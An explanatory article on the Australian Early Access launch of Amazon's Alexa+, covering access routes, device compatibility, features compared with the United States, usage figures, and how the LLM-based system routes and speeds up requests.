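# Alexa+ in Australia: Amazon's Early Access launch of its generative AI assistant

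## What did Amazon launch in Australia, and who could get it?

Alexa+ is Amazon's newest voice assistant. It succeeds Alexa, which has answered questions and controlled household devices in Australia since 2018. Amazon rebuilt the assistant on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT. Alexa+ became available to Australian customers on 6 August 2026 through Early Access, a free preliminary programme. Customers who bought a new device got access immediately, while others had to register and wait for an invitation. After Early Access, Amazon intends to include Alexa+ in Prime, its paid membership for delivery, video and music, and to charge everyone else AU$29.99 a month.

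Most people meet Alexa through a smart speaker, which is a loudspeaker with microphones and an internet connection. Amazon's smart speakers are called Echo, and the Echo Show models add a screen. The speaker starts sending speech to Amazon for processing only after its microphones pick up a wake word, usually "Alexa". A moment later, it answers, plays a song or switches on a lamp. Using a wake word is the most common way to reach the assistant, but people can also press a button and talk, or type, on certain Fire tablets and in the Alexa phone app, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*.

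The original Alexa works well for people who know the right phrase and give one command at a time, but badly for people who ramble. Daniel Wroclawski, who used both versions in the United States, gives an example in Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025). The original required "turn on the kitchen sink light", while Alexa+ also accepts "turn on the light over the sink". Controlling the lights, thermostat and blinds used to take three commands, each starting with "Alexa", but Alexa+ can do it all from one sentence.

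An LLM makes this possible because it is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Users no longer have to match a phrase that a programmer expected. The first tip in Amazon's *Your guide to the first 30 things to try with Alexa+*, written for Australian customers, is to say "Alexa" once and then keep talking, without repeating the wake word before a follow-up question or a change of subject.

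Most people who wanted Alexa+ were waiting for Amazon to enable it on a speaker they already owned. Amazon said in its launch statement that Australians interact with Alexa more than two billion times a year. Surveys suggest that over a third of Australian households own a smart speaker of some kind, with Alexa second in popularity to Google Nest, the newswire AAP reported in Michael West Media's *Ocker reboot makes Alexa ‘authentically Australian’* (2026).

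### The path to August 2026

Amazon (2025) announced Alexa+ on 26 February 2025. Customers in the United States began to receive it the following month and were the only ones who had it for about eight months. It launched in Canada in November, and in other countries through the first half of 2026. The dates below come from Amazon's (2026) page on the international rollout, last updated on 28 October 2026, except those for the United States. The US start date comes from Consumer Reports, and the end date comes from Amazon's (2026) announcement of the full American release.

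| Country | Early Access began | Position on 28 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | March 2025 | Ended February 2026 |
| Canada | 20 November 2025 | Ended 11 June 2026 |
| Mexico | 22 January 2026 | Early Access |
| United Kingdom | 19 March 2026 | Early Access |
| Italy | 15 April 2026 | Early Access |
| Spain | 23 April 2026 | Early Access |
| Germany and Austria | 7 May 2026 | Early Access |
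| France | 26 May 2026 | Early Access |
| Brazil | 18 June 2026 | Early Access |
| Australia | 6 August 2026 | Early Access |
| India | 16 September 2026 | Early Access |
| Japan | 29 October 2026 | Launch the next day |

Australia was the eleventh country to get Alexa+ and the first in the Asia-Pacific region, according to Thurrott's *Amazon’s Alexa+ Assistant Launches in Early Access in Australia*. Thurrott also reported that ten more markets would follow later in 2026. Amazon's timetable is slower, with India and Japan due in 2026 and more than ten other countries in 2027.

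That same promise about 2027 had already caused confusion in Australia. At a London event in early June, Amazon talked about France, gave no official word on Australia, and closed by saying that another ten countries would get the assistant in 2027. Long (2026) inferred from this that Australians should expect nothing until 2027, in *Alexa+ rolls out to more countries, but Australia has to wait*, published on the Australian technology site EFTM. On 4 June, Fenech (2026) reported on a rival site, Tech Guide, that the assistant would arrive within the year, in *Alexa+ fast tracked for Australia before the end of 2026*.

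Fenech was right. Long had reasonably inferred a different date from Amazon's silence. Trevor Wood, a senior manager at Amazon, then confirmed to Long that Australia would get Alexa+ in 2026, and Long updated the article. No one at Amazon named a month at that point. The launch came about nine weeks later.

Amazon showed Alexa+ to journalists in Sydney on Wednesday 5 August. According to the AAP report, Alexa+ drafted a jokey email to move a lunch date, remembered personal details about its users, and identified the song someone wanted, Harry Styles's "Watermelon Sugar", from a vague remark about strawberries. Amazon began rolling it out to customers the next day.

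### Two ways in

Amazon described two routes into Early Access. Customers could buy a new eligible Echo device and opt in immediately. Those who already owned a compatible device could register on Amazon's Australian website and wait for an invitation, which the company planned to send "over the coming weeks". Both routes were free, and neither required Prime. *Amazon's Alexa+ Arrives in the UK, Free During Early Access* (MacRumors, 2026) described the same two routes in Britain in March.

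EFTM's *Alexa+ now available in Australia* (2026) reported on launch day that people could also get access by signing up for the monthly plan. This appears to be a mistake, because according to Amazon's statement, the AU$29.99 plan starts only after Early Access.

A more important disagreement is whether buying a Fire TV device, one of Amazon's streaming devices for televisions, gave customers access. TechRadar's *G’day, Alexa+* (2026) reported that buying an eligible Echo or Fire TV device would sign the customer up automatically. Amazon's launch statement and its Australian guide mention only Echo purchases, and its international page specifies a new Echo device, "or Fire TV in Japan". So an Australian who bought a Fire TV Stick in August to skip the queue probably still had to wait. The confusion is understandable, because Alexa+ does run on some Fire TV devices. TechRadar listed four: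 the Fire TV Stick 4K Select, the second-generation 4K Max and 4K Plus sticks, and the third-generation Fire TV Cube. These could run the assistant once Amazon had given the customer access by another route.

TechRadar also went further than Amazon by using the word "automatically". Amazon said buyers could "opt in", and Gosby (2026), in *Alexa+ lands in Australia with $29.99 non-Prime price*, reported the same for the trade publication Mediaweek. Buyers didn't have to wait for access, but they still had to choose the new assistant. EFTM noted that people who preferred the original Alexa could keep it.

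Amazon's statement does not specify which new devices were "eligible". AAP reported that Alexa+ would be available on all Alexa devices bought from 6 August. British coverage was narrower, with GB News' *How to get Alexa+* reporting immediate access for buyers of new Echo models that Amazon had designed for Alexa+. The safest assumption for Australia is that those models qualified and that buyers of older ones needed to check the product listing.

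A few account rules probably applied in Australia too, though the clearest description of them is on a help page for American customers, Amazon's *Alexa+ Requirements*. In the US, Alexa+ works only with a personal Amazon account, so an Echo on a business account needs a factory reset and a new registration. The account must be set to a supported country, and the device to a supported language. When access comes with a purchase, it belongs to the account that registers the device, so it passes to the recipient if the Echo is a gift.

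### How many people got in

Amazon said it planned to invite "thousands" of Australians, while AAP reported that the assistant would be available at launch to "just tens of thousands of users". Both can be true, because "thousands" can include tens of thousands, and Amazon was counting only invitations, not people who got access by buying a speaker. AAP was describing the gradual rollout to existing owners and did not attribute its figure to anyone, though it may have come from the Sydney briefing. Amazon has not published the number of people it admitted, so "tens of thousands" is the best available estimate of the initial scale.

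The launch was small by either figure. Amazon says "millions of Australians" use Alexa. If that means at least two million, even 100,000 early users would be at most one in twenty. In Britain, Amazon had planned to invite "hundreds of thousands", according to GB News.

### Which devices work

Amazon said in its launch statement that more than 98% of Alexa customers in Australia have a compatible device, and in its Australian guide that Alexa+ is compatible with 98% of customers' Echo devices. A household with one new Echo and one very old one counts as covered in the first figure, which is a share of customers, but its old speaker falls into the incompatible 2% of the second, which is a share of devices. Both figures are Amazon's own, and no outside body has made its own count. They are plausible, though, because Australians had little time to buy the excluded models. T3's *Will your Echo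 device work with Alexa+?* gives a British list of excluded Echo speakers and displays, all released between 2014 and 2018, and Alexa only reached Australia in 2018.

Amazon's guide for Australia identifies the models only as "certain older Echo generations" and sends readers elsewhere to check. Amazon publishes a detailed list for the United States, *Compatibility of Alexa+ with Alexa Built-in Devices*, and another in the British version of the same help page. The two lists differ slightly, and the table compares them with T3's list.

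| Device | Amazon, US help page | Amazon, UK help page | T3, UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo, 1st generation | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Echo, 2nd generation | Excluded | Excluded | Not on the list |
| Echo Dot, 1st generation | Excluded | Not on the list | Excluded |
| Echo Plus, 1st generation | Not on the list | Not on the list | Excluded |
| Echo Show, 1st and 2nd generation | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
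| Echo Spot, 1st generation | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Amazon Tap | Excluded | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| Echo Buds and Echo Auto | Not on the list | Not on the list | Excluded |

Both of Amazon's help pages also exclude the Fire 7 tablet, as well as Fire TVs and tablets that run old versions of Amazon's operating system. T3 reports that "Alexa Built-in" devices, which are other companies' products that contain the assistant, are excluded too.

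Amazon excludes the second-generation Echo twice, but T3 leaves it off its list. Amazon's word should carry more weight on its own product, so Australians with that speaker should assume it won't work with Alexa+. TechRadar's summary that only "first- and second-generation models" miss out is too broad. The second-generation Echo Dot, for instance, appears on none of the three lists.

According to both help pages, an excluded device keeps using the original Alexa even when the rest of the account has moved to Alexa+. A family could therefore have Alexa+ in the kitchen and the original Alexa in the bedroom.

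Amazon built four models with Alexa+ in mind: the Echo Show 8 and Echo Show 11, which have screens, and the Echo Dot Max and Echo Studio, which are speakers only. Amazon says they have more processing power and memory, newer sensors, and more "edge-based computing", meaning the device does more of the work itself and leaves less to Amazon's data centres. Alexa+ doesn't require any of them. Wroclawski ran it on a four-year-old Echo Show 15, which has weaker hardware, and found the new screen layout more responsive than the old one.

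### Has Early Access ended?

Amazon did not say how long the free period would last. Its launch statement and Australian guide explain what will happen "after Early Access" but give no end date. TechRadar reported an end date of 30 November 2026 without naming a source, and the date does not appear in the launch statement, the guide or Amazon's international page. The international page still listed Australia among the Early Access countries when Amazon updated it on 28 October. That does little to confirm or rule out TechRadar's date, since a programme with a month left would also have been listed.

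An end date of 30 November looks early compared with other countries. Early Access lasted about eleven months in the United States and almost seven in Canada, and Mexico's had run for nine months by late October and was still going. Australia's would have lasted less than four. Late in 2025, Amazon would say only that Early Access in the United States was "available through at least January 2026", and it ended in February. TechRadar's date for Australia may also have begun as a minimum and later been reported as a deadline. That is a guess, and it is just as possible that Amazon gave journalists a firm date and kept it off its website.

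As of 5 December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether Amazon closed Early Access in Australia on 30 November, extended it, or never set that deadline. The answer matters little to Prime members, who pay nothing extra for Alexa+ either way. The end of the programme would probably help people still waiting for an invitation, because Amazon (2025) opened the assistant to everyone in Canada when Early Access finished there. People without Prime can still use Alexa+ free if Early Access is continuing, but have to pay AU$29.99 a month if it has ended.

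## What can Australians do with it?

Australians can use Alexa+ to find something to watch, manage a calendar, buy things from Amazon, book a restaurant and control the lights. The fullest descriptions come from Amazon's launch statement and Australian guide, whose examples show what Amazon built the assistant to do but not how well it works. Tom's Guide's *Alexa+ has finally landed in Australia* gives an outside view, but its reporter had only spent an afternoon watching demonstrations at Amazon's media briefing.

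### Conversation, news and entertainment

A fan of the Australian comedy *Deadloch* can ask Alexa+ to recommend something similar to watch. The conversation can start on an Echo Show and continue in the phone app, because Alexa+ keeps the context. It also remembers what people tell it. Amazon said at the launch that if a user mentions that a housemate is vegetarian, Alexa+ takes that into account when it recommends meals or restaurants.

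Tom's Guide reported that Alexa+ can start a conversation without the wake word, but according to Amazon's guide, the user still has to say "Alexa" once at the beginning.

Users can ask for a flash briefing, a short news bulletin from the ABC, News24 or SBS. Amazon lists SBS in its guide but not in the launch statement. For follow-up questions, Alexa+ draws on The Guardian, Reuters, Australian Associated Press and The Associated Press.

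Alexa+ plays music from Amazon Music, Spotify and Apple Music. Someone who has forgotten a title can say "play the song Delta Goodrem sang for Eurovision", and Alexa+ identifies the song and plays it. It can also name a song playing on live radio. It finds shows on Prime Video from a loose description such as "a feel-good Aussie comedy". It also plays podcasts and Audible audiobooks.

### Calendar, documents, shopping and restaurants

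Users can add a calendar entry by saying, for example, "Add date night on Thursday, 7pm to my calendar". They can also dictate an email and then say "make it more formal". Alexa+ rewrites the draft and sends it, without the user needing to touch a phone.

Alexa+ can answer questions using documents that users upload. A user can add a dishwasher manual through the Alexa app and, months later, ask why the light is blinking red. Parents can send it a school newsletter and ask whether an excursion clashes with anything in the family calendar. It can also save a recipe and add the ingredients to a shopping list.

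Alexa+ is most closely connected to Amazon's own shop. When someone says they are running low on dishwashing liquid, Alexa+ checks the price and availability of their preferred brand and asks them to confirm before placing the order. It can also compare blenders, summarise customer reviews and send an alert when a price falls.

Alexa+ can book restaurants through OpenTable, an online reservation service, though presumably only those that take bookings through it. If a user asks for a table for four on Saturday at 7pm, Alexa+ looks for availability, makes the booking and adds it to the calendar. Restaurant booking is the only task on Amazon's Australian list in which the assistant arranges a service with an outside business.

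### Smart home control and Routines

Alexa+ can infer what a user wants from a complaint. If a user says "It's too hot in here", it can adjust the temperature without being told which device or room they mean. Amazon says it can also act unprompted, for example by turning on the air conditioning when it senses that a room has warmed up.

A Routine is a saved series of actions that runs at a set time or when something triggers it. A user can ask for the forecast, advice on clothes and the news at 7 every morning, and Alexa+ saves the sequence as a Routine. Amazon says this could previously have taken 20 taps in the app. Other Routines depend on the weather, such as one that turns on the air conditioning when the temperature is above 35 degrees.

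Routines are not new to Alexa. eSafety's *Amazon Alexa*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, already describes them, along with Voice ID and Visual ID, which recognise household members by voice and face. With Voice ID, one person's "good morning" can start a different playlist from another's.

### Ring cameras

Amazon's two Australian pages conflict on whether Alexa+ already works with Ring, Amazon's brand of video doorbells and security cameras. The launch statement presented parcel checks as already available. A user asks "Alexa, did any packages get delivered today?", and the assistant analyses the doorbell footage and shows whether anyone left a parcel. But on 21 August, about two weeks after the launch, Amazon's guide still read "Coming soon, you will be able to connect your Ring cameras". Users would then be able to ask for a summary of the day, including visitors and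 whether the bins went out.

The guide describes the connection itself as still to come, so it is hard to believe that parcel checks worked from the start and only the daily summary was late. The guide is probably the more reliable of the two accounts, because Amazon has little reason to undersell its own product.

The underlying video search was already available in Australia through Ring's own app with a Ring Home Premium subscription, which cost A$29.95 a month according to ChannelNews' *Ring Launches AI-Powered Smart Video Search*. According to Amazon's *Use Ring AI Features with Alexa+*, a help page that isn't specific to Australia, using the features through Alexa+ also requires a paid plan, called Ring AI Pro, and a compatible Echo Show or Fire TV device. Anyone considering a Ring plan mainly to use it through Alexa+ may want to check first that the connection works.

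### Which promises has Amazon kept?

Besides the Ring summaries, Amazon promised three other features:

- **Tripadvisor:** trip planning through the travel review site.
- **A browser version:** an Australian edition of Alexa.com, for using Alexa+ on a laptop.
- **Visual ID reminders:** messages that Alexa+ holds until its camera recognises the right person. Amazon's American guide gives the example "when you see Dan, remind him it's his turn to walk the dog".

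Amazon gave a timetable only for the browser version, which it said would arrive "in the coming months". That version would suit longer tasks. In the United States, users can paste in a recipe link and ask for a version that fits the family's diet, or check a security camera beside the chat, according to Amazon's announcement of Alexa.com.

As of 5 December 2026, there was no sign that the Australian browser version was open. It isn't late by the standards of other countries. American customers waited about nine months after the first release. British customers waited four months, as *Alexa.com is officially live in the UK* (Wilmot, 2026) reported on 20 July. If Australians wait as long as the British did, their version would open in early December.

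It is unconfirmed whether the other three features have arrived. Amazon's international page, updated on 28 October, mentions none of them in connection with Australia. In Canada, Tripadvisor planning and Ring alerts were both available by the end of Early Access in June, nearly seven months after launch, according to iPhone in Canada's *Amazon Just Opened Alexa+ to All Canadians. Here’s What’s Changed* (2026). If Canada is a rough guide, Australians would have both by about March 2027.

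### What do Americans have that Australians lack?

The biggest difference is the number of outside businesses Alexa+ can work with. The table compares Amazon's two Australian pages with its American guide as it stood on 23 November 2026.

| Task | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant bookings | OpenTable | OpenTable |
| Trip planning | Tripadvisor promised | Tripadvisor and Fodor's |
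| Use in a browser | Promised | Available |
| Visual ID reminders | Promised | Available |
| Ring daily summaries | Promised | Available |
| Ride booking | Not listed | Uber |
| Food delivery | Not listed | Grubhub and Uber Eats |
| Home repairs and cleaning | Not listed | Thumbtack |
| Hair, spa and fitness appointments | Not listed | Vagaro |
| Event tickets | Not listed | Ticketmaster |
| Grocery orders | Not listed as a service | Amazon Fresh, Whole Foods Market and others |

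Australians can have Alexa+ book a restaurant, but unlike Americans, they need another app to get a ride there. If their oven breaks, they can ask Alexa+ for advice or have it look up an uploaded manual, but they can't ask it to compare repairers on Thumbtack, as Americans can. They can also ask whether a singer is touring nearby, but Amazon names no Australian ticket seller through which Alexa+ could buy tickets.

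Amazon has promised Australia only one of these missing partners, Tripadvisor. For Japan, which got the assistant nearly three months later, Amazon has already named future partners for food delivery and tickets, including Uber Eats.

The American guide also lists creative features that neither Australian page mentions, such as generating images, producing a podcast episode on a chosen subject, and writing and performing a song through a service called Suno. Some may work in Australia anyway, since Amazon doesn't claim its Australian guide is complete.

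### What have Australians used Alexa for?

Based on Amazon's figures, Australians seem to have used the original Alexa mostly for commands. The table compares these figures with Amazon's figures for Japan. Amazon reported nearly 30 billion interactions in Japan over three years, so the table shows a third of that as the yearly figure.

| Use | Australia, per year | Share of interactions | Japan, per year | Share of interactions |
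|---|---|---|---|---|
| All interactions | Over 2 billion | 100% | About 10 billion | 100% |
| Smart home actions | Over 600 million | About 30% | Over 2.6 billion | About 26% |
| Questions | 77 million | About 4% | Over 410 million | About 4% |
| Weather checks | Over 34 million | Under 2% | Over 270 million | About 3% |

Australians controlled something in the home about eight times for every question they asked. Shares were similar in Japan, which suggests that the pattern has more to do with the product than with Australian habits.

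The percentages are rough. Amazon doesn't explain what it counts as an interaction, and one command that switches off five lights might count as five smart home actions. The periods may also differ, because Amazon counted the smart home actions over the 12 months before the launch, while AAP's report in Michael West Media dated the 77 million questions to 2025. AAP also called them "general knowledge questions", so they may not include requests for a recipe or a calendar entry. Almost two-thirds of all interactions fall outside Amazon's three categories, and many of those are probably for music.

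The questions were mostly short. Amazon (2025) listed the ones Alexa was asked most often in Australia and New Zealand from January to November 2025. They included how tall Taylor Swift is, how long to cook an egg, when the next Islamic prayer is, and whether a tomato is a fruit or a vegetable, none of which needs a conversation to answer.

Australians may still want to converse with a speaker. They had little reason to try with the original Alexa, which was bad at conversation. Figures from countries that already have Alexa+ show that habits can change. Amazon says Canadians engaged with Alexa+ twice as much as with its predecessor and asked for five times as many recipes. In the United States, Amazon reported twice the conversations and three times the purchases.

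Those increases probably overstate what would happen across all Australian users. The figures come from Amazon and describe people in Early Access, many of whom had asked for the new assistant. Amazon may also count a back-and-forth exchange as several interactions, whereas a single command counted as one. Canadians' use of smart home features also rose by 60%, so people were still giving commands. Australians will probably have more conversations with Alexa+ while continuing to use the old commands.

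### Do Australians want this kind of help?

Amazon paid for a survey of 1,012 Australians to support the launch. In it, 72% said daily home life feels overwhelming, and 23% said they already use voice assistants to save time or reduce their mental load (Tarre, 2026, *Amazon rolls out Alexa+ in Australia via Early Access*, on the trade site ChannelLife). Amazon's launch statement likewise invited customers to "shift your mental load to Alexa+".

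A random sample of that size would be accurate to within about three percentage points. But neither Amazon's launch statement nor Tarre's report names the polling company or gives the questions, so readers can't tell how representative the sample was or whether the wording encouraged people to agree. Even if the 72% is right, it measures how people feel about home life, and someone can feel overwhelmed without wanting an AI assistant. The 23% is more useful because it measures something people do, but it covers every company's voice assistant, so it doesn't show how many people rely on Alexa.

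A reader poll by The New Daily (2026), an Australian news site, suggests the opposite. The site asked whether an Alexa with an Australian accent and slang made readers more inclined to use an AI assistant. Of 1,913 votes, 82% went to "No – it’s just another way for big companies to intrude in our lives", and 5% to yes. This is weaker evidence than a proper survey because readers chose whether to vote, the "no" option included a complaint, and the published percentages add up to 104. Still, the poll covered willingness to use an AI assistant, which the published results of Amazon's survey don't.

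## How does it turn a spoken request into an answer or an action?

The original Alexa worked mostly from rules. For each task, a developer defined an intent, such as setting an alarm, along with sample phrases and slots, which are blanks for details such as the time. When someone said "set an alarm for seven", the software matched the words to the alarm intent, put "seven" in the time slot and ran the code for alarms. It allowed for some variation but couldn't handle a request that didn't resemble any intent.

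People also wrote Alexa's small talk in advance. Amazon said in 2017 that more than a million people had proposed marriage to Alexa, and its writers had prepared answers. *Amazon Rethinks Alexa for the LLM Era* describes a marriage proposal to Alexa+, which generated a refusal with a joke about short-circuiting during the vows.

Alexa+ uses LLMs to work out what the user wants. An LLM by itself can talk about restaurants but can't book a table. To do that, it needs an API, a defined way for one program to request an action from another. The LLM picks the API and fills in the details, and conventional software carries out the call. Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice president in charge of Alexa and Echo, said in Automated's *Daniel Rausch on How Alexa Was Rebuilt for the AI Era* (2026) that the change meant replacing all of Alexa's underlying technology. The replacement took 18 months once the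 models were good enough.

### Following one booking

Suppose someone in Brisbane says, "Alexa, book a table for four on Saturday at seven and put it in my calendar." Amazon has not published a full account of how Alexa+ handles such a request, but it has described many of the parts. The most detailed description is session AMZ305 at re:Invent 2025, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) annual cloud computing conference. The speakers were Sai Rupanagudi, who leads the product team for Alexa AI, and the engineer Luu Tran. Kazuya published an automatic transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. It is good enough for the methods but not for exact wording. Kazuya's earlier version, for example, has a football field in place of a dog's food bowl.

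The table sets out the likely steps and the main gaps in Amazon's account.

| Step | In this request | Where it runs | What Amazon has not described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake word | The speaker detects "Alexa" | Device | No major gap |
| Speech recognition | The system works out the words | Device and cloud | How they divide the work |
| Context and memory | "Saturday" becomes a date | Cloud | How it picks a restaurant if the user names none |
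| Choice of expert | Restaurant booking and calendar | Cloud | Whether one expert handles both |
| Choice of model | A model suited to the task | Cloud | The exact rule, and whether this comes before the choice of expert |
| API calls | Check for a table, book it, add the entry | Cloud and OpenTable | What happens if only the calendar entry fails |
| Confirmation | The user agrees to the booking | Device and cloud | Which actions always need a "yes" |
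| Reply | Speech, plus a display on an Echo Show | Device and cloud | How the system composes the screen |

When the system detects the wake word, "Alexa", it looks up the account, the device and its time zone in the cloud, so that this information is ready when the user finishes speaking. Engineers call this prefetching. The time zone matters in Australia because seven o'clock in Brisbane is eight in Sydney for part of the year.

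The microphones also have to separate the speaker's voice from background noise, such as a kitchen fan. Rausch said longer conversations with Alexa+ require better noise reduction and tighter beamforming, which combines the signals from several microphones to focus on one direction. Amazon's newest Echo devices contain its AZ3 or AZ3 Pro chip. According to AWS's *Next-Generation Personal Assistant*, these chips process speech, audio and images on the device. The LLMs run in the cloud on Amazon Bedrock, a service for running models from several companies. Other AWS services run the supporting code and store the data.

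It isn't clear whether Alexa+ always turns speech into text first. Amazon's Nova Sonic model combines speech recognition, response and speech generation, which older systems split between separate models. An Amazon executive said "components" of it were already in Alexa+, according to a copy of a Verge article on thevergetoday.pages.dev. At least one part of Alexa+ uses a transcript. In *From Demo to Production*, Mehta, Joshi and Sivashunmugam (2026) describe the search system they built at Amazon for finding films and shows through Alexa+. Speech recognition errors reach it as wrong or incomplete titles, such as "Life is Rough" for *Life is Ruff*, or "Catch me if you" when the microphone cuts off too soon.

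Once Alexa+ has recognised the words, it has to fill in details the user left out, such as which restaurant they mean or whether "seven" means 7pm. It can draw on earlier conversations and saved preferences, or ask the user.

The closest public example comes from a press event in Tokyo on 28 October 2026, reported by the Japanese site 楽しいニュース.com in *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026). Mai Maruyama of Amazon Japan asked for a dinner table for four at a favourite restaurant at 7pm on 20 November. Alexa+ checked availability, named a restaurant with a free table and asked whether to book it. When Maruyama agreed, it booked the table and added the dinner to the calendar without a separate request. This was a demonstration using a restaurant called "Alexa Sushi", so it shows how Amazon wants the exchange to go but gives little evidence of how often it goes that way in people's homes.

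The order of the API calls matters because the calendar entry depends on the booking, and the restaurant may only have a table at 7:30. The system has to check availability, get the user's agreement and make the booking before it writes the entry. Separate safety checks, which Amazon calls guardrails, examine the models' inputs and outputs.

### Why did Amazon divide the work among experts?

Amazon says Alexa+ can work with tens of thousands of services and devices. The company organises them into what it calls experts, which are "groups of systems, capabilities, APIs, and instructions" for particular kinds of task. An LLM chooses an expert, then one of that expert's APIs, then the values to send.

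Rupanagudi gave the example of a user asking to be told if Daisy, a golden retriever, hasn't been fed by noon. The experts for notifications, reminders and calendars all seem plausible choices for this request. Tran called choosing the expert probably the most important and difficult step, because the system can hardly recover from a wrong choice. If Alexa+ sends the restaurant request to the reminder expert, the user may end up with a reminder to book a table.

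Experts also help to keep prompts short. A prompt consists of the user's words, Amazon's instructions and any background information given to the model. Adding examples of requests and the correct API calls helped at first, but Tran's team added more whenever they found a bug, and accuracy fell. Some examples contradicted others, and the model followed particular examples too closely and missed important instructions among the rest. Even telling the model to use the "create reminder" API to create a reminder did harm, because the API's name already made that obvious.

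Context engineering means choosing what information to give the model for each request. A list of the lights in a house helps the model with "turn on the lights", but makes it worse at "play some music". Tran compared the work to squeezing a balloon, since fixing one area caused trouble in another. Being selective saves processing time and removes distractions, but leaving out too much is risky. Without the right list of speakers, a model might treat a home with five speakers as having 67, and send the music to one that doesn't exist.

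Amazon also wanted to keep the services people already used. It rebuilt the music and smart home systems around generative AI but left the interfaces for outside developers in place, according to *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+* (Yoshitake, 2025). A Spotify director quoted there said this had insulated Spotify from the complexity of the overhaul.

Some requests will have no suitable expert. The original Alexa would say it couldn't help, but Rausch said the team adopted a "no dead ends" rule for Alexa+, so it should at least explain what it can't do yet and where the user might get it done.

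### Which model does the work?

Amazon said in February 2025 that Alexa+ sends each request to the model on Bedrock that suits it best, from a selection that includes Amazon's Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. Users don't choose the model. Rausch said in June 2026 that Amazon's models handle most of the traffic.

Rausch said that Alexa+ combines more than 70 "trained models". Chain Store Age's *Amazon offers next-gen Alexa model as Prime perk, puts in wide release* reported the same number of LLMs, which is probably too many, because Tran said that several of the models are not LLMs. A command like "Alexa, stop" doesn't need one. Tran also said that a smaller, purpose-built model can answer questions about a school timetable that a parent has emailed as a PDF. Feeding the whole document to an LLM would take longer, and the system would have to determine each time whether the document was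 relevant.

The team initially had to use many models because the early ones had different weaknesses. They kept doing so because it let them balance accuracy against speed, computing capacity and cost. Bedrock lets them replace a model while the service is running. The difficulty is choosing the right model for each request. Running every model on every request and picking the best answer would avoid having to choose in advance, but use far more computing power.

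Mehta and colleagues give the clearest account of how one part of Alexa+, its video search, decides how to handle a request. It tries the methods that need the least computing first and uses more demanding ones only when necessary. The system starts by labelling the titles, people and genres in the request. If the labels match the catalogue's categories, an ordinary database search returns results in 200 to 300 milliseconds. A vaguer request, such as films for date night, may need an LLM and take several seconds.

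This works badly when a request looks easier than it is. "New Dean Potter documentary" looks like a simple search for a person and a genre, but that search misses the film because Potter, a climber, is its subject and isn't in the cast list. The system therefore always runs a second search, based on meaning, alongside the first. In Amazon's tests, adding fallbacks like this raised the score for requests garbled by speech recognition from 0.50 to 0.71, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The score for requests about a film's tone or plot stayed at 0.53.

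Small specialised models were about 20% more accurate at labelling than a much larger general LLM. They were also more consistent, giving the same label for 99.5% of repeated or reworded requests, against 94.6% for the LLM. These are Amazon's own results for video search, and the booking system may work differently. Still, they support Tran's point that a bigger model isn't always better for a narrow job.

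### How does it get its facts?

An LLM is trained on text that stops at a certain date, so it lacks recent information such as last night's football score. It can also produce a wrong answer that sounds confident. Alexa+ therefore uses grounding, which means it finds relevant information and gives it to the model along with the question. The usual method of grounding is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

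If someone asks about a bushfire, for example, the system can search recent news reports, add the relevant passages to the prompt and have the model answer from them. For the American launch, Amazon named The Associated Press, Reuters and The Washington Post among its sources, and said it had more than 200 other outlets. Grounding the answer in these reports makes an invented answer less likely, but the answer can still be wrong if the search finds the wrong article or the model misinterprets the text.

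Video search limits the model more strictly. The model only ranks films and programmes that the system has already found in the Fire TV catalogue, so it can't make up a title. Restaurant booking could work similarly if the assistant offered only tables that OpenTable had returned, but Amazon has not said whether it enforces this limit.

### What if a business has no API?

Amazon built a way for Alexa+ to use the websites of businesses that don't have a suitable API. In Amazon's example, a user's oven is broken, and Alexa+ goes to Thumbtack, an American service for finding tradespeople, signs in, arranges the repair and reports back. Amazon says the user doesn't need to supervise.

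Alexa+ probably has less freedom than that suggests. In a description for developers, Yoshitake says the business defines the steps and tasks that customers can complete on its site, and Alexa+ follows them. This is safer than letting a model click around an unfamiliar website, but it limits Alexa+ to businesses that have signed up. It is also likely to be slower than an API and easier to break, for example by moving a button. Amazon has not named an Australian business that uses this method.

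Alexa+ can also pass work to another company's AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks. Amazon's early partners included Suno, for making music. In an interview reposted in Kowatek's *Rebuilding Alexa*, Rausch said the other agent can use a different model from the ones in Alexa+.

### How did Amazon make it fast enough?

People will wait while a chatbot types, but they expect a light to come on almost at once. Rupanagudi said Alexa+ has to respond within a couple of seconds. Amazon was worried about latency, the delay before a response, well before launch, according to internal documents from August to November 2024 obtained by Fortune (2024). Tran said that when the team first reached the accuracy it wanted, "everything was so slow".

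The team started with familiar methods, which helped but not enough. Besides prefetching, it ran independent API calls at the same time and began work before the user had finished speaking. For example, the system can start looking for an expert that handles reminders as soon as it hears "Let me know when".

Most of the remaining delay came from the LLMs. A model reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens, and Tran said these models took at least hundreds of times longer to write a token than to read one. The team therefore kept the output as short as possible. For customers' requests, it also switched off chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This saved a lot of time, but chain of thought can improve accuracy.

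**Prompt caching** saves the model from processing the same text again. Much of the prompt, including the description of Alexa+ and the list of experts, is the same for every request, so the system stores the model's work on that part and reuses it. The fixed text must come first, because a change near the beginning makes the stored work for everything after it unusable. Models tend to give more weight to instructions near the end, though, so the fixed rules at the beginning may have less influence. Prompt caching is now a standard feature, but Tran said the team had to develop it with AWS and its model suppliers.

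**Shortening the inputs**, which Tran called minification, removes tokens the model doesn't need. If a smart light has a long identification code, the system replaces it with a short label before the input reaches the model, then restores the code afterwards. This also helps caching, because it makes requests from different households more alike. But models divide text into tokens differently, so a shortcut that works for one may not help another.

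**Instruction tuning** usually means training a model to follow instructions. In Tran's talk, it meant rewriting the instructions to be shorter and clearer, sometimes with suggestions from the model. Shorter instructions take less time to read, but an editor can cut a sentence that turns out to matter.

Redesigning the APIs had the largest effect. The team combined several small APIs into one larger one, so the system consulted the LLM fewer times. In the booking example, separate calls to find the restaurant, check the time and reserve the table might become two, one to find a table and one to book it. A combined call is less flexible, since it suits common requests better than unusual ones.

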